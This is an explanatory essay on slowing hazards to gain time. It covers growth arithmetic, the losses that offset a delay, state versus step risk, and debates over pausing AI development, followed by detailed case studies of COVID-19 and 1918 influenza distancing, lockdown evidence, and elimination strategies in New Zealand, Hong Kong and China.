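# Slowing a hazard at its source to gain time

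## How slowing a hazard gains time, and how to measure it

Slowing a hazard means acting on its source so that it reaches a harmful level later than it otherwise would. Health authorities slow an epidemic by keeping people apart. Inspectors slow a weapons programme by holding a state to a limit on enriched uranium, and governments slow climate warming by cutting methane emissions. Biologists have paused some of their own experiments, and some researchers and company heads now want to slow the development of artificial intelligence. People usually want the extra time to develop a vaccine, negotiate a treaty, make a repair or understand the hazard better.

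Some hazards cannot be slowed to gain time. An asteroid on course for Earth arrives when its orbit brings it, but astronomers can lengthen the warning time, which is the time between learning that a hazard is coming and its arrival. The National Academies, the scientific advisory bodies of the United States, list early detection first among the capabilities that planetary defence requires. Engineers also have to find out what the object consists of, because a strike that would push a solid body off course may work differently on a loose pile of rubble. With enough warning, they could prevent the impact rather than delay it. Lindley Johnson, planetary defense officer at NASA, calls an asteroid impact the only natural disaster that humanity now has the technology to prevent completely. Observing an asteroid does not change its path. As the magazine Astronomy (2025) recounts, further observations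 showed that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would miss Earth, but its orbit had stayed the same.

*On the Value of Advancing Progress*, a 2024 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, sorts the possible ends of humanity by what determines their timing. An asteroid impact or a supervolcano would come at the same time however fast humanity progressed. The timing of nuclear war or resource exhaustion depends on progress, so if all progress ran a year ahead, the end would come a year sooner too. Ord used this distinction to examine whether faster progress is good, but it also applies to slowing hazards, because people can postpone a hazard only to the extent that its date depends on what they do. The distinction doesn't exactly match the one between natural and man-made hazards, since a natural hazard such as a virus can spread through human contact.

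### Three ways to slow a hazard

People can postpone the start of a hazard, lower its growth rate, or add steps before the harmful act.

A border closure that keeps a virus out of a country for a month delays the whole course of the epidemic by a month. Each day of closure gains one day, provided nothing builds up behind the barrier.

Distancing inside the country lowers the growth rate of a hazard that is already present. The hazard keeps growing, and the time gained depends on how far it still had to grow.

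Added steps leave the hazard in place but require more work before a decision can be carried out. A missile crew that must first fetch and fit a warhead cannot launch in minutes. A state that holds only low-enriched uranium must enrich it further before it has enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, and the time this would take is its breakout time. The delays from added steps add up in full only if the steps must be done one after another. A step that can be done in advance, in secret or alongside another step adds little or nothing. The time gained can be small, but it may matter most when it extends the decision time, which is the minutes, hours or days a leader has to choose a response before events force the choice or take it away.

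### The arithmetic of growth

For a hazard that grows at a constant rate, the gain follows from a short formula. An amount x₀ that grows at rate r reaches x₀eʳᵗ after time t. Setting this equal to the harmful level X and solving for the time gives

T = ln(X/x₀) / r

If a hazard is at 1 percent of its harmful level and doubles every 10 days, roughly as an epidemic may in its first weeks, it will reach that level in about 66 days, because growing a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings.

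| Measure | Arrival (days from now) | Days gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | – |
| Halve the present amount once | 76 | 10 |
| Halve the growth rate for 30 days, then stop | 81 | 15 |
| Halt all growth for 30 days, then stop | 96 | 30 |
| Halve the growth rate for good | 133 | 66 |

Halving the present amount removes one doubling, so it gains only 10 days. To gain 66 days that way, people would have to cut the hazard to a hundredth of its present size. Halving the growth rate makes every remaining doubling take twice as long.

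Slowing a hazard gains less time the later it starts. If a hazard doubles every 10 days, permanently halving its growth rate gains 66 days when the hazard is at 1 percent of the harmful level, 33 days at 10 percent, and 10 days at 50 percent. A temporary measure gains its duration multiplied by the fraction of growth it removes, so a month at half speed gains about two weeks. A measure gains more than one day for each day it lasts only if it makes the hazard shrink. If the hazard halves every 10 days for 30 days instead of doubling every 10 days, the measure gains 60 days.

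The formula fails when the growth rate changes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a period when frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given date, helps to build its successors. In this scenario, the period lasts 18 months at full speed, and AI advances through the upper half of the capability range in the last three. An estimate based on the average rate would put the dangerous part far too early.

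Gan also calculates the arrival delay, which is how much later a hazard reaches a stated harmful level because of a measure. For each level of capability, Gan subtracts the date when the full-speed path would have reached it from the date when the slowed path does. The delay can differ between levels. If the slowed path falls a year behind early on and then catches up, the delay is twelve months at a low level and zero at the top. A claim that a measure "gained a year" therefore means little without the level at which the year was gained.

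### What takes the time back

The net time gained is the arrival delay minus three kinds of loss. Rebound occurs when a hazard returns faster after people lift the measure that slowed it. Leakage occurs when other actors cancel part of the slowdown by increasing their own activity. Displacement occurs when a slowed actor switches to another, often hidden, route to the same end.

Suppose a state is 24 months from a nuclear weapon and an agreement halts its open programme for 12. On paper the weapon now arrives in month 36. During the halt, however, its engineers go on drawing up designs and storing parts, and they work faster once the halt ends, which brings the date forward to month 33. That is a rebound of 3 months. Firms abroad step up their own production and sell the state components it can no longer make, and the date moves to month 31, a leakage of 2 months. The state also shifts some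 of the work to a hidden plant, and this displacement takes back another 4. The weapon arrives in month 27:

12 − 3 − 2 − 4 = 3 months of net time gained

In practice, these losses are hard to separate. If the foreign components go to the hidden plant, an analyst could easily count the same months twice, so it is safer to compare the final date with the date that would have held without the agreement. The result can also be negative. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that badly implemented pauses in AI development could do more harm than good. Outsiders can watch an open programme, but once the work has moved to a hidden site, they may learn of the weapon only when it is finished. The agreement would then have lengthened the arrival delay but shortened the warning time, which the subtraction leaves out.

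How much of one actor's cut leaks, meaning that others offset it, depends on how the actors' contributions combine. Greenhouse gases add up, so if one country cuts ten tonnes and others respond by emitting three more, 30 percent of the cut has leaked. In a race, the hazard arrives when the first actor reaches it, so a halt by the leader gains at most the time the runner-up needs to catch up. In Gan's scenario, that time is about a year for frontier AI, based on an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

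### State hazard and step hazard

Even a large net gain in time may not be worthwhile if the extra months are themselves dangerous. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risk, which accumulates with time spent in a condition, from step risk, which comes with making a transition, however long it takes. The EA Forum's reference page *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risk with asteroids. Without any effort at deflection, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. This reasoning applies to the total danger from unknown asteroids, not to a single known asteroid that would hit on a particular date. The page's clearest example of step risk is the arrival of advanced AI.

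Gan turns the distinction into a sum. Let F be the level that a technology has reached, running from 0 to 1, h(F) the state hazard per month at that level, k(F) the step hazard per unit of progress, and t′(F) the time that each unit of progress takes. Before any protective work, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Only the state term depends on time, so going slowly increases it and leaves the step term unchanged. If the total hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent.

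If a transition takes 10 months, with a state hazard of 0.002 a month and a step hazard of 0.10, the total hazard is 0.12. Stretching it to 20 months and changing nothing else raises the total to 0.14. If people use the ten extra months to prepare, and the preparation halves the step hazard, the total falls to 0.09. Preparation must remove a fifth of the step hazard to offset the extra exposure. It may also lower the state hazard, and in Gan's model safety research reduces both in the same proportion. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause adds only 0.018 of hazard from waiting and cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. But Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match an outside judgment of how much such a regime would help, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not evidence that safety research works that well.

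A serious argument against slowing down at all rests on state hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a world in which the danger in any year depends only on the level of technology. That world must pass through every level to reach a safer one, and speed changes only how long it spends at each, so moving faster reduces the total danger. Stopping is the worst choice, because a hazard that stays above zero forever eventually makes catastrophe certain. For step hazards, they find that changing only the date of a step does not change the probability of catastrophe. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high.

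Their argument concerns technology as a whole, and they acknowledge that much depends on this. It holds when everything that affects the danger speeds up or slows down together. In their own counterexample, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, 1/(1+t)², which reduces the hazard as calendar time passes. If technology grows as (1+t) to a power below one, the total danger over all time is finite and civilisation may survive. If the power is above one, the total is infinite and civilisation cannot survive. Acceleration is fatal in this case because technology outgrows protection, which improves on a fixed schedule.

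So the dispute is largely about what protection depends on. Some protection takes calendar time, because legislatures have to pass laws, rival states have to build trust, and doctors have to follow patients for years to see late side effects. Other protection comes from the same laboratories as the danger, so a general slowdown would delay both. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves concede that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than any change in the overall speed of research. Most of the measures people have tried or proposed similarly slow one hazard while letting work on its remedies continue.

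### Four questions for every case

Evaluating any measure that slows a hazard means asking how much time it gained, what people gave up for that time, what they used it for, and how much of it they lost when the measure ended or others kept adding to the hazard.

The time gained is always an estimate, because nobody can observe when the hazard would have arrived without the measure. Analysts estimate that date from a model, from a similar place without the measure, or from how fast the hazard was advancing before the measure began. Officials who imposed a measure have an interest in a large estimate.

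Slowing a hazard costs money, restricts freedom and forgoes benefits, and it exposes people to the state hazard of the added months. Bostrom compares waiting for safer AI to a heart patient who postpones an operation until a better surgeon is available, while the disease continues. Judgments of how long to wait depend on which harms are counted. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) counts only threats to humanity's survival, and in its example a year's delay lowers the risk from AI by about 1 percent and adds 0.0001 percent of natural risk. Bostrom counts the 170,000 people who die every day, many of whom a successful AI might save, and favors much shorter delays.

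*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes between using the time to learn how harmful a technology is and using it to reduce the harm, whether through laws and institutions that take time to build or through technical remedies such as vaccines. Its model assumes that harms are harder to mitigate once a technology operates at large scale, which would make a month gained early more valuable than one gained late. Work done during a delay counts as a use of the delay only if it would otherwise have come too late, so a vaccine that would have been ready before the epidemic peaked even without the slowdown does not count.

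The losses are the hardest to judge in time to act on them. Leakage and displacement can begin as soon as a measure starts, but displacement is often hidden, and rebound appears only after the measure ends. An estimate made while the measure is in force therefore tends to overstate the gain.

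## Social distancing in the first wave of COVID-19

In early 2020, governments tried to slow the spread of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, by keeping people apart. They closed schools and theatres, banned gatherings and, in many countries, ordered people to stay at home. Doctors had no vaccine and no drug specifically for the disease. Officials hoped to gain enough time to prepare hospitals, expand testing and eventually develop a vaccine.

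### The reproduction number and the SIR model

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2, ten cases lead to twenty more, and those to forty. If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last, and the epidemic shrinks. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the value of R at the start of an epidemic, before anyone is immune or has changed their behaviour.

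The SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Let S be the share who can still catch the disease and I the share who are infected. Everyone else has recovered and is immune. Two equations then describe the epidemic:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. An infection lasts 1/γ days on average, so an infected person would infect R₀ = β/γ people in a fully susceptible population. As people become immune, more contacts are with people who can't be infected, and R falls to R₀S, where S is the share of the population still susceptible. The number of infected people peaks when R reaches 1, when S has fallen to 1/R₀.

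The epidemic continues past its peak because the many people infected then still pass the disease on. By the end, the share of the population that has caught it, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R₀z).

A worked example from McMaster University starts with an R₀ of 2.5 and cases that double every six days. If one person in 10,000 is infected at the outset, and people cut their contacts for as long as the epidemic lasts, the equations give these results:

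| Contacts | R at the start | Doubling time | Time to peak | Infected at the peak | Infected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.5 | 6 days | 12 weeks | 23% | 89% |
| Cut by 20% | 2.0 | 9 days | 17 weeks | 15% | 80% |
| Cut by 40% | 1.5 | 18 days | 30 weeks | 6% | 58% |

Health officials used "flattening the curve" to mean delaying and lowering the peak of infections. Cutting contacts by a fifth delays the peak by five weeks and lowers it by 34 percent, but reduces total infections by only 11 percent.

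The peak falls more than the total because it includes only people infected at the same time. With unchanged contacts, 60 percent of the population has caught the disease by the peak and 37 percent has already recovered, which leaves 23 percent infected. With a fifth fewer contacts, 50 percent has caught it by the peak and 35 percent has recovered, which leaves 15 percent. Infections come more slowly, so more of the early patients have left hospital before later ones need their beds. The total falls less because the epidemic still keeps growing until half the population has caught the disease.

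All this assumes that people keep their distance until the epidemic ends. If they distance so strictly that almost nobody catches the disease, almost everybody remains susceptible, and R returns to nearly 2.5 when they stop. The epidemic then starts again from a lower level. If they instead cut their contacts by a fifth until the epidemic ends, only 20 percent of people are still susceptible. R is then 0.5 even at normal levels of contact, so no second wave follows. Stricter temporary measures are therefore followed by larger rebounds, unless a vaccine arrives first.

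### The American cities of 1918

Before 2020, much of the real-world evidence for distancing came from the influenza pandemic of 1918. In *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, Markel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) compared 43 cities over 24 weeks. They calculated excess deaths by subtracting the usual number for the season from the weekly deaths in census reports. They used newspapers and health department records to work out when each city closed its schools, banned gatherings or enforced isolation and quarantine. They timed each city's response from the day when excess deaths passed twice the usual level of deaths from influenza and pneumonia. New York acted 11 days before that day, Philadelphia 8 days after it and St Paul 35 days after it.

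In the worst week, the 21 quickest cities had a median of 68 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 126 in the 21 slowest. Over the whole period, the medians were 451 and 580. The quickest cities therefore had a 46 percent lower peak and a 22 percent lower total, roughly the pattern the SIR model predicts.

The study is weaker evidence on delay. Markel and colleagues found that deaths peaked 18 days after the first measure in cities that acted quickly and 11 days after it in cities that acted slowly. But they counted from the date of that measure, so a city that acted a week sooner would have a week longer before its peak even if the peak came on the same date.

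*Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (CIDRAP News, 2007) reported two more studies. Richard Hatchett, Carter Mecher and Marc Lipsitch examined 19 kinds of measure in 17 cities and found that those acting early had peak death rates about 50 percent lower. However, cities that had held deaths down at first were at greater risk of a severe second wave once they relaxed the measures. *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Bootsma and Ferguson, 2007) estimated that San Francisco, St Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City cut transmission by up to 30 to 50 percent. Even the most successful of the 16 cities it studied lowered total deaths by only 10 to 30 percent, because so many residents were still susceptible when the restrictions ended.

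Few cities kept their measures for more than six weeks. Markel and colleagues named 18 cities that had a second peak, including Denver, and found no city where it came while the first set of measures was still in force. This is better evidence of cause than comparing different cities, because each city is compared with itself.

Lipsitch told CIDRAP News that the main benefit of slowing transmission was time to develop a vaccine. His remark that "anything else is just delay" goes a little too far, because reducing contacts around the peak also means fewer people catch the disease after the epidemic has stopped growing. Hospitals can also save more patients when they have free beds.

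In *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, the economist Robert Barro (2020) doubted that the measures had saved many lives. Cities may have kept restrictions longer because more people were dying, which would hide some of the benefit. Barro therefore used distance from Boston, where the autumn wave began, to predict how long each city would keep its measures, since distant cities had more time to prepare. Longer measures clearly lowered peak deaths relative to the average week, but their effect on total deaths was small and statistically insignificant. Each type of measure lasted only about a month on average. Barro's method is least reliable for total deaths, because in that analysis distance and form of government only weakly predict a city's measures.

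Some of the underlying dates are also in doubt. Markel and colleagues credit Chicago with acting two days before deaths rose sharply. Barry (2007), in *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, found in the city's own report that Chicago did little more that day than order teachers to inspect pupils, while the state banned public funerals. Chicago took its most tangible step three weeks later. According to the University of Michigan's *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions* page, the studies of the 1918 pandemic nevertheless became a basis for the pandemic guidelines of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

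### The days gained by closing Wuhan

On 23 January 2020 the Chinese authorities stopped all transport in and out of Wuhan, the city of 11 million where the first known outbreak occurred. By then 4.3 million people had left in less than two weeks, many for the Lunar New Year.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, compared the dates on which the virus reached other Chinese cities before and after the closure of Wuhan, and estimated that the closure delayed its arrival by 2.9 days on average. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions*, simulated travel between more than 3,200 areas of the world and found a delay of about three days elsewhere in mainland China. Other countries gained somewhat more, as the number of cases arriving from mainland China fell by 77 percent at first, but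 it rose again within two to three weeks as travellers brought the virus from other Chinese cities. For Japan, *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics* estimated a median delay of two days to a major epidemic.

Travel restrictions gained little time because the virus was already spreading elsewhere. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that cases doubled every 4.2 days, so even halving the number of infected people who reached a city would have gained it only about four days. In their simulation, cutting travel to and from mainland China by 90 percent, with no other change, delayed the Chinese epidemic by two weeks at most. Also lowering transmission by 25 percent moved the peak from around the start of May to late June.

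Tian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about combining measures. In their model, 744,000 people outside Wuhan would have had confirmed infections by 19 February without intervention. The closure alone would have reduced this to 202,000, and the national emergency measures alone to 199,000. With both in place, the authorities confirmed fewer than 30,000. The reduction from the closure alone looks large, since a three-day delay at that doubling time would remove only about 40 percent of cases, and Chinazzi and colleagues found a reduction of about 10 percent by the end of January. The two models agree better on the delay than on the number of infections prevented.

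Some cities used the extra days to begin emergency measures before finding a case. In these 125 cities, doctors confirmed an average of 13 infections in the first week of the outbreak, compared with 21 in the 171 cities that started later.

### Report 9 and the limits of a flatter curve

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, known as Report 9. The team simulated individuals who meet at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. It assumed an R₀ of 2.4. Of every 1,000 infected people, about 44 would need a hospital bed, 13 of those would need critical care, and 9 would die.

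*Squashing the curve?*, by the mathematics writer Marianne Freiberger (2020), explains the two strategies the team compared. Mitigation slows the epidemic but leaves R above 1, while suppression pushes R below 1. The best mitigation strategy combined isolating the sick, quarantining their households and distancing older and vulnerable people for about three months. It would halve deaths and cut peak demand for care by two-thirds. Even so, at least 250,000 people would die in Great Britain, and patients would need eight times as many critical care beds as the National Health Service (NHS) could provide.

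Suppression could keep demand within capacity, but only if the whole population kept its distance, the sick isolated themselves, their households quarantined, and schools and universities closed. The team warned that relaxing these measures would bring a second epidemic, and that a more successful first suppression would leave more people susceptible to it. People might therefore have to live with restrictions for perhaps 18 months or more, until a vaccine was widely available. The team also tested restrictions that would switch on and off with the number of patients in intensive care.

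The government had planned for mitigation until a few days before the Imperial report came out. Freiberger reports that the Imperial team changed its conclusion only when new data from Italy and Britain doubled its estimate of the demand for intensive care. The government announced stricter advice on the day the report came out and ordered a lockdown a week later.

### How much the lockdowns did

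By early May the first wave was receding across western Europe. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how much government interventions had contributed in 11 countries. Testing had missed most infections, so they inferred infections from the deaths recorded weeks later. They estimated that R had fallen from an average of 3.8 to 0.66, and that lockdowns on their own reduced it by 81 percent. They compared actual deaths with the number expected if R had stayed at its starting value, and concluded that the interventions had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May.

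According to the critical essay *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

Critics objected to how the model attributed changes in R to government measures. Flaxman and colleagues let R change only on the dates when governments introduced measures, so if people had begun to stay at home a week before an order, the model still had to attribute the change to one of the orders. European governments introduced most of their measures within the same four weeks, usually with the lockdown last. Mader and Rüttenauer (2022), in *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality*, regard this lack of variation in timing as an obstacle to any robust estimate from the first wave.

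Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in a commentary on *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, added that R falls by itself as people become immune. However, immunity explains little of the 82 percent fall in R. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that no more than 4 percent of the population had caught the virus by May, which would lower R by about 4 percent in the SIR model.

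Voluntary caution is the more serious difficulty. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that R would have fallen somewhat without government action, so their hypothetical epidemic overstates deaths. They also noted that it leaves out patients who would have died because hospitals were full, which understates deaths. Their results also contain evidence of voluntary caution, since they found R below 1 in all 11 countries, including Sweden, which banned large gatherings but never ordered people to stay at home.

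Other comparisons also suggest a smaller role for stay-at-home orders. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 in Europe* linked school closures, bans on mass gatherings and the closure of some businesses to fewer cases, but found no additional effect of stay-at-home orders. In the United States, *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) compared customer visits to businesses in neighbouring areas under different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, of which legal restrictions accounted for only 7.

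Defenders of lockdowns can also cite Sweden. *The unseen toll* (Ege, Mellace and Menon, 2023) compared Sweden with a synthetic Sweden, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the pandemic, until the end of September 2020. People in the real Sweden reduced their movements less. A mandatory lockdown might have prevented up to about 4,400 of the 46,554 deaths from all causes that the country recorded in that period.

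Hatchett had met the same objection in 2007, when critics of the 1918 studies asked whether people had obeyed the rules or kept apart out of fear. Hatchett told CIDRAP News that what mattered was that transmission fell when cities acted. That is a fair answer for someone deciding whether to act at all, but it does not help with the choice between advice and compulsion, where the burdens differ most. Overall, the evidence supports a large effect from distancing in all its forms and a smaller, uncertain additional effect from compulsory orders.

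### One week earlier

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) concluded in its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* that the government should have imposed the lockdown of 23 March 2020 a week earlier. According to modelling the Inquiry accepted, about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by 1 July. The Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, put the reduction at 48 percent in her statement on the *Module 2 Report*.

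The size of this effect follows from exponential growth. If a lockdown makes cases fall at the same rate whenever it begins, starting a week earlier divides every later figure by the factor by which cases would have grown in that week. A 48 percent reduction corresponds to cases doubling about once a week. Report 9 had assumed that cases doubled every five days early in the epidemic, and at that rate starting a week earlier would have made an even larger difference. The advice of 16 March had probably already slowed the spread before the lockdown.

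The estimate only counts deaths up to 1 July, so it leaves out any later deaths among people who would have avoided infection under an earlier lockdown but remained susceptible. The Inquiry also found that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. It rejected the view that the government was wrong to order a lockdown on 23 March, because by then ministers had no acceptable alternative.

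### What hospitals and testing programmes did with the time

In Wuhan, officials used new beds to slow the epidemic as well as to treat patients. The National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultation on Social Distancing for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) describes an analysis of the city's outbreak in three stages. The reproduction number (R) was 3.86 before the city's closure. It fell to 1.26 under travel bans, masks and home quarantine, but the epidemic was still growing. From 2 February, officials also moved patients into designated hospitals, put people who might be infected into temporary hospitals, schools and hotels, screened the whole population and confined residents to their homes. R then fell to 0.32. Because officials took these steps at the same time, nobody can tell how much the isolation beds contributed.

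In England, hospitals postponed planned operations and discharged patients who were fit to leave, which freed thousands of beds. The NHS opened a temporary hospital in a London conference centre within two weeks, but it treated only a few dozen patients that spring because it was little needed and lacked staff. Discharging patients also risked spreading the virus to care homes. Hospitals sent about 25,000 people to them between mid-March and mid-April, before the government required each patient to be tested.

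Most European countries could at first test only severely ill patients and people at high risk. The Inquiry found that limited testing had kept British ministers from seeing how far the virus had spread, and that many officials wrongly believed the country was well prepared. Britain stopped tracing contacts in the community on 12 March. Its laboratories expanded quickly during the lockdown, but England did not launch a national contact-tracing service until 28 May, more than two months after the lockdown began. Singapore, which had improved its contact tracing after the SARS outbreak of 2002, had by mid-March kept infections low without closing schools or workplaces.

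The greatest failure was poor planning for the period after the first lockdown. None of the four UK governments had a strategy for leaving the lockdown when they entered it, and the Inquiry found that none gave enough attention to a second wave. England lifted most restrictions on 4 July despite advice that this was high-risk. Cases rose again in autumn, and England entered a second national lockdown on 5 November, about seven months after the first. The Inquiry judged that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the second lockdown.

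### The costs, and why the accounts disagree

British economic output fell by about a fifth in the second quarter of 2020. At their height, school closures affected more than 1.5 billion students worldwide. Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021), in *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared Dutch primary pupils' test results from before and after an eight-week closure. The pupils had lost about a fifth of a school year of learning, roughly as much time as the schools were shut, even though the Netherlands had good internet access and a short closure by international standards.

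Health suffered too. The Inquiry found that the message to stay at home, though effective, risked discouraging people from seeking medical help they needed. In England the waiting list for planned hospital treatment grew from about 4.5 million before the pandemic to more than 7 million in 2022. Some of that backlog would have built up even without a lockdown, because hospitals full of COVID-19 patients would have had to postpone operations.

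Officials had little evidence to help them weigh such costs. The National Academies found only a handful of studies on the cost-effectiveness of distancing. Those studies dealt with influenza and left out much of the economic and social damage.

Later cost-benefit studies disagree mainly because they compare lockdowns with different alternatives. Flaxman and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 million deaths prevented assumes that people would otherwise have carried on as normal. Ege and colleagues compared a compulsory lockdown with Swedish advice and voluntary caution. If their upper estimate for Sweden applied to all 375 million people in Flaxman's 11 countries, compulsory lockdowns would have prevented about 160,000 deaths, roughly a twentieth as many. This scaling is crude, but it shows that the choice of alternative can change the estimated benefit twentyfold, even before an analyst assigns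 it a monetary value. The choice also changes the estimated cost. If frightened customers would have stayed away from shops and restaurants anyway, much of the lost output was due to the epidemic rather than the orders.

Analysts also differ in how they value the lives saved. Most of those who died were old, so counting years of life saved gives a smaller benefit than counting every death equally. Estimates of the cost of lost schooling depend on forecasts of what the children will earn decades later.

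In spring 2020, nobody could know how many deaths social distancing would prevent and how many it would only postpone. That depended on how soon a vaccine would arrive and whether people could keep infections low until then.

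## Waiting for vaccines in New Zealand, Hong Kong and China

New Zealand, Hong Kong and mainland China kept infections very low for about two years or longer, until vaccines were widely available. All three followed an elimination strategy, which aims to end local transmission rather than slow it. They quarantined travellers at the border, traced the contacts of each case and locked down a district or a whole country when the virus got through. The virus spread widely in all three during 2022. New Zealand and Hong Kong had gained about the same amount of time, but Hong Kong's peak death rate was about 18 times New Zealand's, mainly because far fewer of its old people had been vaccinated.

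### How long the delay had to last

Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and vaccine developers began work at once. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later.

Vaccinating most of the population took about as long again. Hong Kong's vaccination figures in *Lessons learned from the fifth wave of COVID-19 in Hong Kong* begin on 26 February 2021. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one billion people in China had completed their vaccination by September 2021. New Zealand received its doses later than many countries, but more than 80 percent of its people had had two by the end of 2021, according to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024). A country therefore had to hold out for 20 to 24 months after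 the genome was published to get most of the benefit of vaccination. A country that lost control after ten months would have its epidemic just before the first doses arrived.

Nobody knew these dates in March 2020, so governments that chose elimination were betting that a vaccine would arrive while their people and economies could still sustain the policy.

Without controls, all three places would probably have had their main wave in spring 2020. Infections instead peaked in March 2022 in New Zealand and Hong Kong, a delay of about 22 months, and in late December 2022 in mainland China, a delay of about 32 months.

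### New Zealand

New Zealand ended local transmission by June 2020 with a seven-week national lockdown and, apart from small outbreaks, kept the virus out for the next 14 months. In August 2021 the Delta variant, which spreads more easily than the original virus, reached Auckland, and a new lockdown failed to eliminate it. The government kept the city under restrictions for months while health workers vaccinated as many people as they could, and gave up elimination at the end of the year. When Omicron, a still more transmissible variant, took hold in early 2022, 95 percent of people aged 60 and over had received two doses. *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage* (Smith, Hakim and colleagues, 2022) reports that deaths peaked at 2.1 per million people a day.

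COVID-19 had caused or contributed to an estimated 5,500 deaths in New Zealand by January 2024, according to the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned, in *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026). Nearly all came after the country had opened. Excess deaths are a better measure of the whole period because they also reflect deaths that the controls caused or prevented. *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Senanayake and Lyon, 2025) put them at 2,849 from 2020 to 2023, or 2.0 percent of expected deaths. Many comparable countries had close to 10 percent.

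That figure is uncertain. Plank and his colleagues first estimated 1,040, but government statisticians then revised the population downwards, mostly among older people, which lowered the number of expected deaths. The central estimate also ranges from 316 fewer deaths than expected to 4,073 more, depending on which earlier years are used for comparison. In *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) find that New Zealand had 21 fewer deaths than expected per 100,000 people from 2020 to 2022, while England and Wales had 268 more and the United States had 405 more. At the rate of England and Wales, New Zealand would have had nearly 14,000 excess deaths by the end of 2022, so it matters little whether its true figure is slightly above or below zero.

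New Zealand made good use of its time to vaccinate people but planned poorly. According to The Spinoff, the Royal Commission's first report found that the government had no "plan b" when elimination failed, and that officials had missed the chance to prepare one during the 14 quiet months. Chris Hipkins, the minister in charge of the response in 2021, told the Commission that everyone had been focused on "right now".

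The Commission's two reports disagree about the length of Auckland's last lockdown. The first judged it justified because it gave Māori and Pacific communities more time to get vaccinated. But it also noted that two Australian states had reopened at lower vaccination coverage with no associated rise in cases, and that a faster rollout in Māori and Pacific communities would probably have shortened the lockdown. The second found that the lockdown had lasted longer than it needed to, according to RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026). The second report also recommended that governments present any future elimination strategy as temporary from the start.

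### Hong Kong

Hong Kong recorded only 213 COVID-19 deaths from February 2020 to the end of 2021. It had offered vaccines for ten months when Omicron spread from a quarantine hotel in January 2022. By then, 80 percent of people aged 30 to 59 had received two doses, compared with 49 percent of those over 60 and 18 percent of those over 80.

By 21 March 2022 Hong Kong had reported 5,906 deaths, 96 percent of them among people aged 60 and over. Daily deaths peaked at 37.7 per million people, among the highest rates any place had reported in the pandemic. *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths* (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 13,500 more people died over the whole year than expected, an excess of 27 percent. Overloaded hospitals added to the toll. In the peak weeks an infected person was about three times as likely to die as earlier or later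 in the wave.

Smith and colleagues calculate that unvaccinated people over 60 died at 21 times the rate of those with at least two doses. The true ratio is probably smaller. Their death counts and death rates imply that they divided by the number of unvaccinated people in March, after many had hurried to get a dose. Using the December number instead, the ratio is about 6. They also had no data on other illnesses, so they could not tell whether the unvaccinated were frailer to begin with.

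Even so, wider vaccination might have prevented half to three-quarters of Hong Kong's 5,655 deaths among people over 60. If everyone in that age group had died at the same rate as people of their age with two doses, the city would have had between 1,400 and 2,800 of these deaths, depending on which month's numbers one uses.

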